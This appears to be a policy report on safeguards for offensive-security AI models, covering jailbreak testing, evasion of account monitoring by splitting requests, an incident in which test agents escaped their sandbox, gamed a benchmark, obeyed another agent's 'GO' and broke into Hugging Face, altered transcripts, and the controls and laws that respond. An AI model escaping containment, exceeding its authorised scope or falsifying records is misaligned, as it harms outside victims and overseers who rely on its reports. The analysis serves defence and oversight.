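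A universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests, so screening misses are no longer independent: a criminal who gets through once can use the same method again. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100, an AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models and safeguards. It tested the best one on CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws. With blocking turned off, the jailbreak hardly weakened the model, which solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% normally. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded 10% of the time, and OpenAI's changes then reduced this to zero.

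The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards before the model's release, and often developed them within hours. OpenAI had given the institute more information about the safeguards than a real attacker would have. The company worked to close the gaps the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Astra did better in September, when four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with exploit development, but it then countered them. Failing to find a jailbreak is weaker evidence than finding one, because the next team may try something different.

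### Attacks in small steps

An attacker may not need a jailbreak if each request looks harmless. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic designed Fable 5's cyber classifier to block harmful requests made in a single message.

An intruder who wants to copy every invoice from a dental clinic's website might ask a coding agent for a function that downloads an invoice by its number, then a loop that runs it on a list of numbers, then a spreadsheet sorted by patient. An accountant moving old invoices to a new system might make the same three requests. The Chinese group that misused Claude Code in 2025 split up its attacks in a similar way.

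Weak evidence from many exchanges can add up. Suppose a filter flags 1% of an honest developer's exchanges and 10% of an attacker's disguised ones. If a provider ended sessions at the first flag, it would interrupt 63% of honest sessions that ran to 100 exchanges. If it waited for five flags, it would stop about 0.3% of those honest sessions and 98% of the attacker's sessions of the same length.

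An attacker can respond by dividing the same 100 exchanges equally among ten accounts. The chance that any of them reaches five flags is then less than 2%. The provider has to work out that the accounts belong together, perhaps from a shared payment card or repeated work on the same code. Stolen accounts make this harder. The French-speaking hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the stolen keys' real owners, so an unusual pattern in one account could come from two people.

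These calculations assume that flags on honest users are independent, but for security professionals they aren't. A penetration tester may trigger the filter in half of a day's exchanges and look far more suspicious than a careful thief. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool". It may review an account more closely, in some cases using a human reviewer, after repeated attempts to chain exploits or search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. It can then monitor the account more, tighten the filter, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the user. For a tester with genuine contracts, being invited to apply is much better than being banned, but it helps little if their application has already failed.

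### Confidential customers

A provider can notice patterns like these only if it keeps records of what an account did earlier, and many customers don't want it to. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep the customer's prompts and answers after processing them. A bank may insist on this to protect its code, and a penetration tester may do so to protect clients. A filter can still check each exchange as it happens, but if an attack comes to light a month later, the provider has no conversation to examine.

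OpenAI has had a similar problem with a separate monitor, which checks for signs that Astra is acting outside its user's instructions. The monitor also covers customers with zero data retention, but OpenAI cannot always explain to them in detail why it stopped a conversation. Some API requests have no lasting identifier connecting them to earlier ones, so OpenAI checks them individually but cannot link them into a sequence or automatically pause the conversation. If its misuse monitoring has the same gap, an attacker who works in small steps would benefit.

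With automated review, such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, employees do not have to read every suspicious conversation. A provider could go further and store only the number of flags for each account. This would keep some record of past flags without storing the client's secrets, but an honest customer would find it very hard to contest the number because nobody could look up what had caused the flags.

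Anthropic prioritized monitoring by launching Fable 5 with required data retention, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Storing conversations also creates a risk, because a security team's history can include unfixed flaws and working exploits. A thief who got into the provider's records could learn how to attack many companies at once.

Providers can see less about individual users when people use a model through another company's product. A code-review service might send requests from 5,000 developers through one OpenAI account. If one developer is preparing an attack, OpenAI sees only a single customer with an occasional suspicious request. The service can attach a safety identifier to each request to distinguish its developers, which lets OpenAI restrict just one of them. Without identifiers, OpenAI may have to choose between leaving the attacker's access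 in place and cutting off the whole service.

When a developer updates a filter, the change can reach other companies' platforms later than its own. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on 6 August, first in its own apps and platform, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Such a delay matters more when the update closes a known gap, because attackers can move to a platform that still has the old version.

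### Anthropic's release pause

By late November 2026 Anthropic had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public because its misuse classifiers were, according to chief executive Dario Amodei, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause has already delayed some launches and is to last until the classifiers improve.

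Amodei did not limit this statement to cybersecurity, so the weakness may lie partly in the filters for biology. He also gave no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how far the classifiers fell short or check whether Anthropic has met its standard when it resumes releases. It is still an unusually damaging admission for the company to make. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

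Anthropic had made the opposite choice for biology in June, when it released Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and refined the filter while people used the model. Anthropic said that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the benefits to users. But a broad filter becomes less attractive as models improve. Each missed request can do more damage, so the provider has to lower the blocking threshold further. In the invented example, the last reduction blocked 3,746 legitimate requests for each additional malicious one. A more accurate classifier could catch the same attackers with fewer false alarms, but developing one takes time.

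The pause does not affect the Fable models already on the market, and it keeps newer ones from honest developers. Vetted defenders could benefit if Anthropic gives them the new models during the pause, because they would have a longer head start over attackers who depend on the public release.

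## Keeping agents within authorised targets

Background checks and filters do little when an honest user's agent attacks a system that nobody authorised it to touch. This happened to OpenAI in July 2026, when hundreds of agents taking one of its security tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark. It had turned off its usual misuse filters because blocked requests would have hidden what the models could do. The later break-in involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

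Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet connection. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package store called Artifactory. Many sandboxes shared this store, which could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that agents found previously unknown flaws in the store and got online through it. They also found they could leave messages there for one another.

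The agents that did this were mostly stuck. Some ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw can't be exploited. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the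 attackers were a few per cent of the total at most. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to the research model.

The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym, which accepts a secret value as proof of a successful exploit. Within about four hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate that value. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no further check. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a second check would disqualify anyone who had got the value by cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool that check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scoring worked.

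By 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken full control of at least one machine, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

Many of the agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped because the user had not asked for an attack on a real company. It resumed when a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission although no human had given any. A few agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it.

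### Missed warnings and later changes

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, during training. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The package store broke down on 4 July under the agents' heavy use. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had a new board by the next day.

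Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about a separate attack on its research systems. In that attack, agents had gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's servers.

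OpenAI then shut down the research model, locked away its parameters and removed the package store from the test environment. Whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing, OpenAI now requires a monitor to read its reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also changed its training to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from other agents without the authority to issue them.

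OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but by then the company had studied the incident closely and knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the June alert led to no action.

The outside investigation also had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, covered little outside the week of 7 to 13 July and could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report mentions any important cuts. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong objected to its narrow scope and argued that a report should not be called independent if the company under investigation can redact it. The criticism of the scope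 seems right, especially since agents took over OpenAI's own servers after that week. The findings on motive are more reliable, because they rest on about 1,300 transcripts and are unflattering to OpenAI.

The break-in was unusually large, but agents at other companies have also left their sandboxes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has described similar cases and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

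### The honeypot test

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test based on honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders. The model gets a difficult assignment, with services that are easy to hack but off limits placed next to the authorised target. At the dental clinics, the target might be a well-defended copy of the invoice website, with a payroll server beside it that still has its factory password.

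When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, it reported how often its models exploited the forbidden services without safety instructions in the prompt. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so in 5.51% of runs, GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07% and GPT-6 Astra in none. The rate for GPT-5.6-Cyber was almost 80 times that for GPT-6 Cyber, the next specialised model.

A rate of 0.07% means seven expected events in 10,000 runs, compared with 551 for GPT-5.6-Cyber. For a single user the risk is small, but it adds up across a company. Suppose a security firm has 20 testers who each start ten agent runs a day, 250 days a year:

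**20 × 10 × 250 × 0.0007 = 35 events a year**

The true number could be much lower, because many jobs have no tempting target within reach. Codex also gives its models standing instructions to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments with another test that OpenAI created after the break-in, running models in the ordinary Codex harness with those instructions cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. But the number could also be higher, because real jobs may run longer than the test, and in July agents became more likely to join the message board the more they reasoned.

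The calculation also treats every run as independent. If agents can communicate, one that leaves its scope can hand stolen passwords to all the others, so a single failure can turn into hundreds.

Astra's zero may not differ much from GPT-6 Cyber's 0.07%. If the 0.07% came from a single event, there were about 1,400 runs. A model with no events in 1,400 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 0.2%, at 95% confidence. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers saw Astra go beyond its scope.

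A low rate is also less reassuring if the models can detect that they are being tested. A model with security training has learned what a honeypot is, and an easy target next to an explicit ban might look like one. The model could then behave well in the test and worse on a customer's network. This concern is realistic because the July agents reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them. But neglected servers are common in real companies, which makes the decoys harder to recognise.

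Telling an agent that it is being tested does not always keep it within scope. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran an exercise in which agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. The prompt described the task as an exercise, listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems they were not. OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond that scope, two with GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest with another lab's models. Agents may take fewer precautions if they assume that every system they encounter is part of the exercise.

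OpenAI could test how much recognition matters by comparing runs in which the models' reasoning shows signs of suspicion with runs in which it doesn't. It could also hide decoys in copies of customers' ordinary projects. Neither method would be conclusive, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that affect what it does.

### Sandboxes and network allowlists

Even at a rate of 0.07%, barriers outside the model are still needed. The most basic is a sandbox, which works the same way whether the agent goes beyond its authorised targets because of a mistake, a planted instruction or its own decision. If a payroll server is outside the sandbox, the agent cannot log in to it even with the right password.

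Sandboxing makes some legitimate commands fail. A program may need a file from another folder, or a test may need a database that is unreachable from the sandbox. Security testers have more trouble than other developers because their tools often need direct control of the network or the operating system. They can build a copy of the target inside the sandbox, but the copy may lack the faulty setting that makes the real system vulnerable.

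A sandbox can fail if the agent breaks through it or finds a shared service that connects the inside to the outside. In July, that service was the package store. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed it was secure, but the agents found unknown flaws in the store. Companies should therefore put as few shared services as possible inside a sandbox and place a second barrier around those services.

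A network allowlist specifies the only addresses an agent can contact. The dental clinics' tester could allow only the test copy of the website and a package store. Connections to a mistyped address would then fail, even with a permissive model. An allowlist is probably the most useful control for penetration tests, because the contract already lists the targets and someone can copy them into the settings.

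An allowlist takes work to maintain because websites load material from other addresses, cloud servers change theirs, and testers need the open web to look up new flaws. People often respond by allowing a large, popular site, but if anyone can upload material there, an agent could use it to send out stolen data or pass on messages. The July agents used public pages on Hugging Face itself to exchange commands and results with the servers they had taken over. An allowlist also cannot permit some actions at an address and block others. If the contract covers the invoice pages but not the appointment system, and both are on one server, the agent can reach both.

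### Permission profiles and short-lived credentials

A scoped permission profile sets what an agent can do in one kind of job, such as which folders it can read or change and which addresses it can contact. OpenAI recommends that Daybreak customers state which systems and actions are authorised, then use a profile to enforce those limits. Later text can override limits stated only in the prompt, as happened with the agent that obeyed "GO", but nothing the model reads can alter a profile enforced by the software around it.

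Someone has to write a profile for each job and update it when the job changes. A security firm with many short contracts might find this tedious and reuse a broad profile from an earlier client, which would leave that client's systems open to the agent. Profiles also contain human errors. If the clinics gave the tester another company's address by mistake, the software would treat that company's system as an authorised target.

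Credentials need their own limits because agents use the ones they find. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face keys that their owners had exposed on the internet, and it posted them on the message board. If the keys had expired after an hour, they would very likely have been useless by the time the agent found them.

Expiring keys interrupt users' long jobs unless something renews the keys automatically. Automatic renewal brings back part of the risk, because an agent that controls the renewing program can keep getting new keys. A one-hour limit also gives little protection against a fast attacker. The July agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's system to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, and each step took much less time. In the attack on OpenAI's systems, agents stole the key that the package store used to sign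 logins, which let them create new administrator credentials at any time.

OpenAI had also given many of its test agents the same login to the package store. A shared login makes it hard to cut off one agent without stopping all of them.

### Reviewing actions before they run

In Codex's full-access mode, the agent runs commands without a sandbox or approval. In August 2026, OpenAI began strongly encouraging Daybreak customers to switch to auto-review through the app's default settings and design. This mode keeps the sandbox on. When an action needs permissions beyond the sandbox, a second model examines it first and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

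Auto-review interrupts people less than asking them to approve every step, and it checks the fiftieth request as closely as the first. However, it adds some delay, uses extra computing and occasionally blocks legitimate work. Penetration testers are probably blocked more often than other users, because the reviewer checks for destructive behaviour and their work can resemble it. A company can reduce these blocks by writing its own review policy, which could include the contract's list of authorised targets.

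OpenAI ran auto-review on a sample of the July transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. Whether that would have stopped the attack depends on what happens after a block. Most of the actions Hugging Face counted were unsuccessful, but the agents still got in. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of forbidden actions, and an agent tries 20 different ways to reach the payroll server. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 64%. If the software ends the session after three blocks, the chance falls to 14%.

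Auto-review can also miss an attack because it examines only actions that need extra permission. If the sandbox already allows connections to the live website, an attack on that site may never reach the reviewer. One model may also judge another too leniently. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the huge number of July transcripts. One agent played down the deception in a malicious code change, and a second suggested that the first had overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change. A reviewer that accepted such approval would repeat the mistake that led to the break-in. Using a reviewer from a different company might help, but it would mean sending confidential code to a second provider.

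### Logs

A log of an agent's actions can help stop an attack only if someone or something reads it in time, but it is also very useful to investigators afterwards. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them matched credentials from its own investigation. Without those records, the two companies might have taken much longer to realise they were investigating the same attack.

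Agents produce far more material than people can read. Analysing about a week of activity took the outside researchers roughly $400,000 worth of model usage, which OpenAI provided free. A small security firm could not afford that, so it would have to choose a few events to watch for, such as a connection to an unlisted address or the use of a credential that the agent was never given. The firm also has to protect the logs, which contain its clients' secrets.

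An agent may also try to falsify the record. At least 20% of the July agents in the researchers' sample showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false results in places. The examples were small, easy to notice and meant to fool the automatic scorer. The researchers rarely saw attempts to deceive people. OpenAI says no such attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use, so the two accounts may refer to different records. In either case, the safest log is one that a separate machine writes and the agent cannot reach. It includes a record of network connections that does not depend on the agent's description of its own commands.

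### Administrator settings in Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot

These limits are weak if developers can turn them off. Administrators can lock some settings for everyone and decide which models staff may select. OpenAI advises limiting a permissive model to the few testers who need it, which also keeps other developers from accidentally starting an attack with it.

Staff who occasionally need the model have to ask for access and wait, and some may instead use a personal account, which the company cannot control. A company that bans the specialised models still needs the other limits, since neither of the models that broke into Hugging Face was specialised.

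Claude Code and GitHub Copilot have similar controls, though they divide the work differently:

| Control | Codex | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandbox around the agent's commands | Sandbox that a developer or company can turn on | Temporary GitHub machine for the cloud agent; the terminal version runs on the developer's computer |
| Network | Access depends on the sandbox settings | List of approved internet domains | Firewall with an allowlist for the cloud agent |
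| Review | Auto-review or the user's approval | A classifier or the user's approval | The user approves tools in the terminal; a person reviews the cloud agent's changes |
| Administrator | Controls access to Daybreak and its models | Can impose settings that staff cannot override | Can decide which models members may select |

Copilot's cloud agent has an advantage because it runs on a machine that GitHub deletes afterwards, separate from the developer's saved passwords. A person reviews the agent's changes before they enter the main code, but that review cannot stop an attack the agent has already made over the network. Like Codex's sandbox, the Copilot agent's firewall does not cover outside tools that a company connects to the agent. Claude Code usually runs on the developer's own computer, so its sandbox has more to protect, including saved passwords.

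Many developers have two or three of these agents installed. If a company restricts Codex but not the others, the unrestricted agents can still use the same files, network and saved credentials.

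## Law and public oversight

A company can lock the settings of its own developers' tools, but not anyone else's. Laws can punish attackers, restrict exports of attack tools, or impose duties on model developers. Many of these laws predate offensive-security models, and courts have barely begun to apply them to AI agents.

### Computer-misuse law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation or to exceed one's authorised access. It applies equally when an intruder has an AI agent type the commands. Without changing the law, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

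The difficult cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act are about authorisation. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police officer took money to look up a number plate in a police database. He broke his department's rules but was entitled to use the database, so the Supreme Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the Act. By the same reasoning, an approved customer who uses GPT-6 Cyber for a forbidden purpose has probably not hacked OpenAI, and the crime begins when the attack reaches somebody else's computer.

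The flaw in the dental clinics' website resembles a real one. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and an associate found that an AT&T web page would reveal an iPad owner's email address to anyone who entered the right serial number in the page's URL. They used a script to collect about 114,000 email addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer, but in 2014 an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. The court did not settle whether changing a number in a URL is a crime when the server does not check who is making the request.

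Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The researcher must be testing solely to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. Someone who lets an AI agent run unsupervised against a live website may have trouble showing that the test was designed to avoid harm. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop the website's owner from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

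Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 contained no defence for researchers when it came into force. A later amendment made it a crime to supply a program while believing it is likely to help someone commit a hacking offence. A provider that vets its customers has good evidence that it believed otherwise, but one that resells access to anybody who pays might not. Nobody seems to have tested this law against a company that supplies an AI model.

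Criminal law works fairly well against dishonest customers and account thieves if the police can identify and reach them, which they usually can't when the offenders are in North Korea. It works poorly when an agent exceeds its scope on its own, because the user did not intend the break-in and prosecutors cannot charge a model.

### Export controls on intrusion software

The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control, and each writes the lists into its own law. In 2013 members added tools for "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade detection or defeat a computer's protections in order to take data or run an outsider's commands. The controls cover the systems that generate, deliver or direct such programs and the technical knowledge needed to develop them, but not the finished exploit as such.

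In 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls on intrusion software. Security researchers objected strongly because the rule covered knowledge of how to develop such software, which makes up much of a good vulnerability report. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to send a working exploit to a maintainer in Germany, or to explain it to a foreign colleague in the same office. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. Commerce dropped the draft, and in 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response from the controls.

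The current US rule took effect in March 2022. An exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies send most of these tools to most countries without a licence. It excludes embargoed countries and many customers in places such as China and Russia. It also excludes any sale where the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

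OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to build exploits, so a lawyer could argue that it is software specially designed to generate intrusion software. The argument would be much weaker for GPT-6 Astra, a general model, even though Irregular found the two broadly comparable. A control based on what a product was designed for could therefore cover the specialised model but not a general one with nearly the same skill.

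Hosted access raises another problem because the customer never receives the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. The law firm adds that a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill's supporters therefore seem to think the department lacks that power, but in June 2026 Commerce acted as though it already had it.

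### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

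Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to chip exporters about specific customers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce relied partly on its power to stop exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, but the regulations limit that power to particular countries.

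The government and Anthropic gave different reasons for the order. A senior official told FOX Business that the company had responded recklessly to problems with its release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Other models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, so the order probably kept very little from attackers.

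On 22 June OpenAI released its improved GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted customers, while Anthropic remained "in limbo with the U.S. government", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) asked why a rival with similar capabilities had met so little resistance. One reason may be that Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the general public, but that does not explain the restriction on Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Just Security notes speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had named a supply chain risk in February, but no public evidence confirms this or rules it out.

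Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Besides training the new classifier, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. Mayer Brown reports that another, unnamed developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

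The order also left organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws without any access to it for two weeks. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed the settlement but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to strike down the order. The settlement may leave the court with nothing to decide, in which case Commerce's claim to power over hosted models would remain untested.

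### Government testing

Ten days before Commerce sent its letter, Executive Order 14409 set out a less strict procedure. Developers can volunteer to give the government a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark, and officials help choose the partners who get early access. The order states that nothing in this procedure authorises mandatory licensing.

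The White House finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests in early August (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*) but would show them only to selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework leaves important terms undefined, including what counts as a sufficient national risk (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). Smaller developers objected to the secrecy (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*), which leaves them unable to prepare for the tests. In September, the framework was still not public (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

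Two public bodies do much of the technical work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models and their safeguards under agreements with developers. In June it examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extraordinarily strong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs simulated attacks and searches for jailbreaks. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company in two of ten runs, and Mythos in three of ten. Ten runs each are too few to show which model was better, but both could sometimes complete the attack.

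Neither body can stop a release. AISI depends on developers for access, and its strongest sanction is to publish its findings. CAISI can only advise, but it advises the department that sent Anthropic the letter, so American developers have a good reason to cooperate. Officially voluntary testing may therefore work much like an approval process. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed licensing law as in effect formalising what the administration already does. It also reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The Director of National Intelligence leads the force, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

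Capacity is a serious constraint. OpenAI released at least six models with advanced cyber skills between late June and the end of November, or about 1.2 a month. If five developers kept up that pace and the government took its full 30 days over each model, it would usually have six under test:

**5 developers × 1.2 models a month × 1 month = 6 models**

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a required government check would bind developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that, because there are about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Others favour private assessors, including Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. In endorsements collected by Capitol Releases,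 he calls for a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world results. However, developers would choose their own verifiers, and lenient verifiers might attract more business.

### What the EU requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

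A voluntary Code of Practice details the Act's requirements, and developers can follow it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks, including cyber offence, which covers the automated discovery of vulnerabilities and the generation of exploits. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and send the EU's AI Office a report before they put a model on the market. The Code suggests several safeguards, such as limiting API access to vetted users at first and widening it gradually. Daybreak fits that description, but the Code does not specify how thorough the vetting must be.

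Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This second power is probably the clearest legal means anywhere of stopping a model such as GPT-6 Cyber, although the Commission would normally use it after release and does not appear to have used it yet.

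### US state law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, in which companies write and publish their own safety frameworks.

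SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If a criminal used an offensive-security model such as GPT-6 Cyber to write exploits and then directed the attack, it would seem to fall outside that definition, however great the damage. For chemical and biological weapons, the definition also includes cases where a model gives a human expert-level help.

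*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California officials have proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. Congress could override some state rules. One federal draft, the Great American AI Act, includes a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

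### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major frontier AI proposals before it, and none had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a Commerce Department regulator that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | What it would change for a model such as GPT-6 Cyber |
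|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan's revised version) | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator could evaluate and block the model, but OpenAI would have no fixed standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | A licence for each advanced model | OpenAI would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for unintended actions; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators could watch the model in development, and OpenAI could owe compensation if its agents attacked an outsider |

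The FRONTIER Act has changed since July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original as a uniform national standard meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revision instead sets a minimum that states can exceed.

The effect of the MONITOR Act would depend heavily on what counts as a release. GPT-6 Cyber, a further-trained version of the already marketed Astra, went first to a few selected customers. If the regulator treated it as covered by Astra's approval, the loss of refusals, which is the most important change here, would go unreviewed. But requiring a fresh approval for every change in behaviour might leave security teams waiting months for a model that refuses them less often.

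The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would help a company in Hugging Face's position. It would help victims less when a customer deliberately used the model to attack them, because the model would have done what its user intended. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, while OpenAI went from its first specially trained cyber model to GPT-6 Cyber in under seven months.

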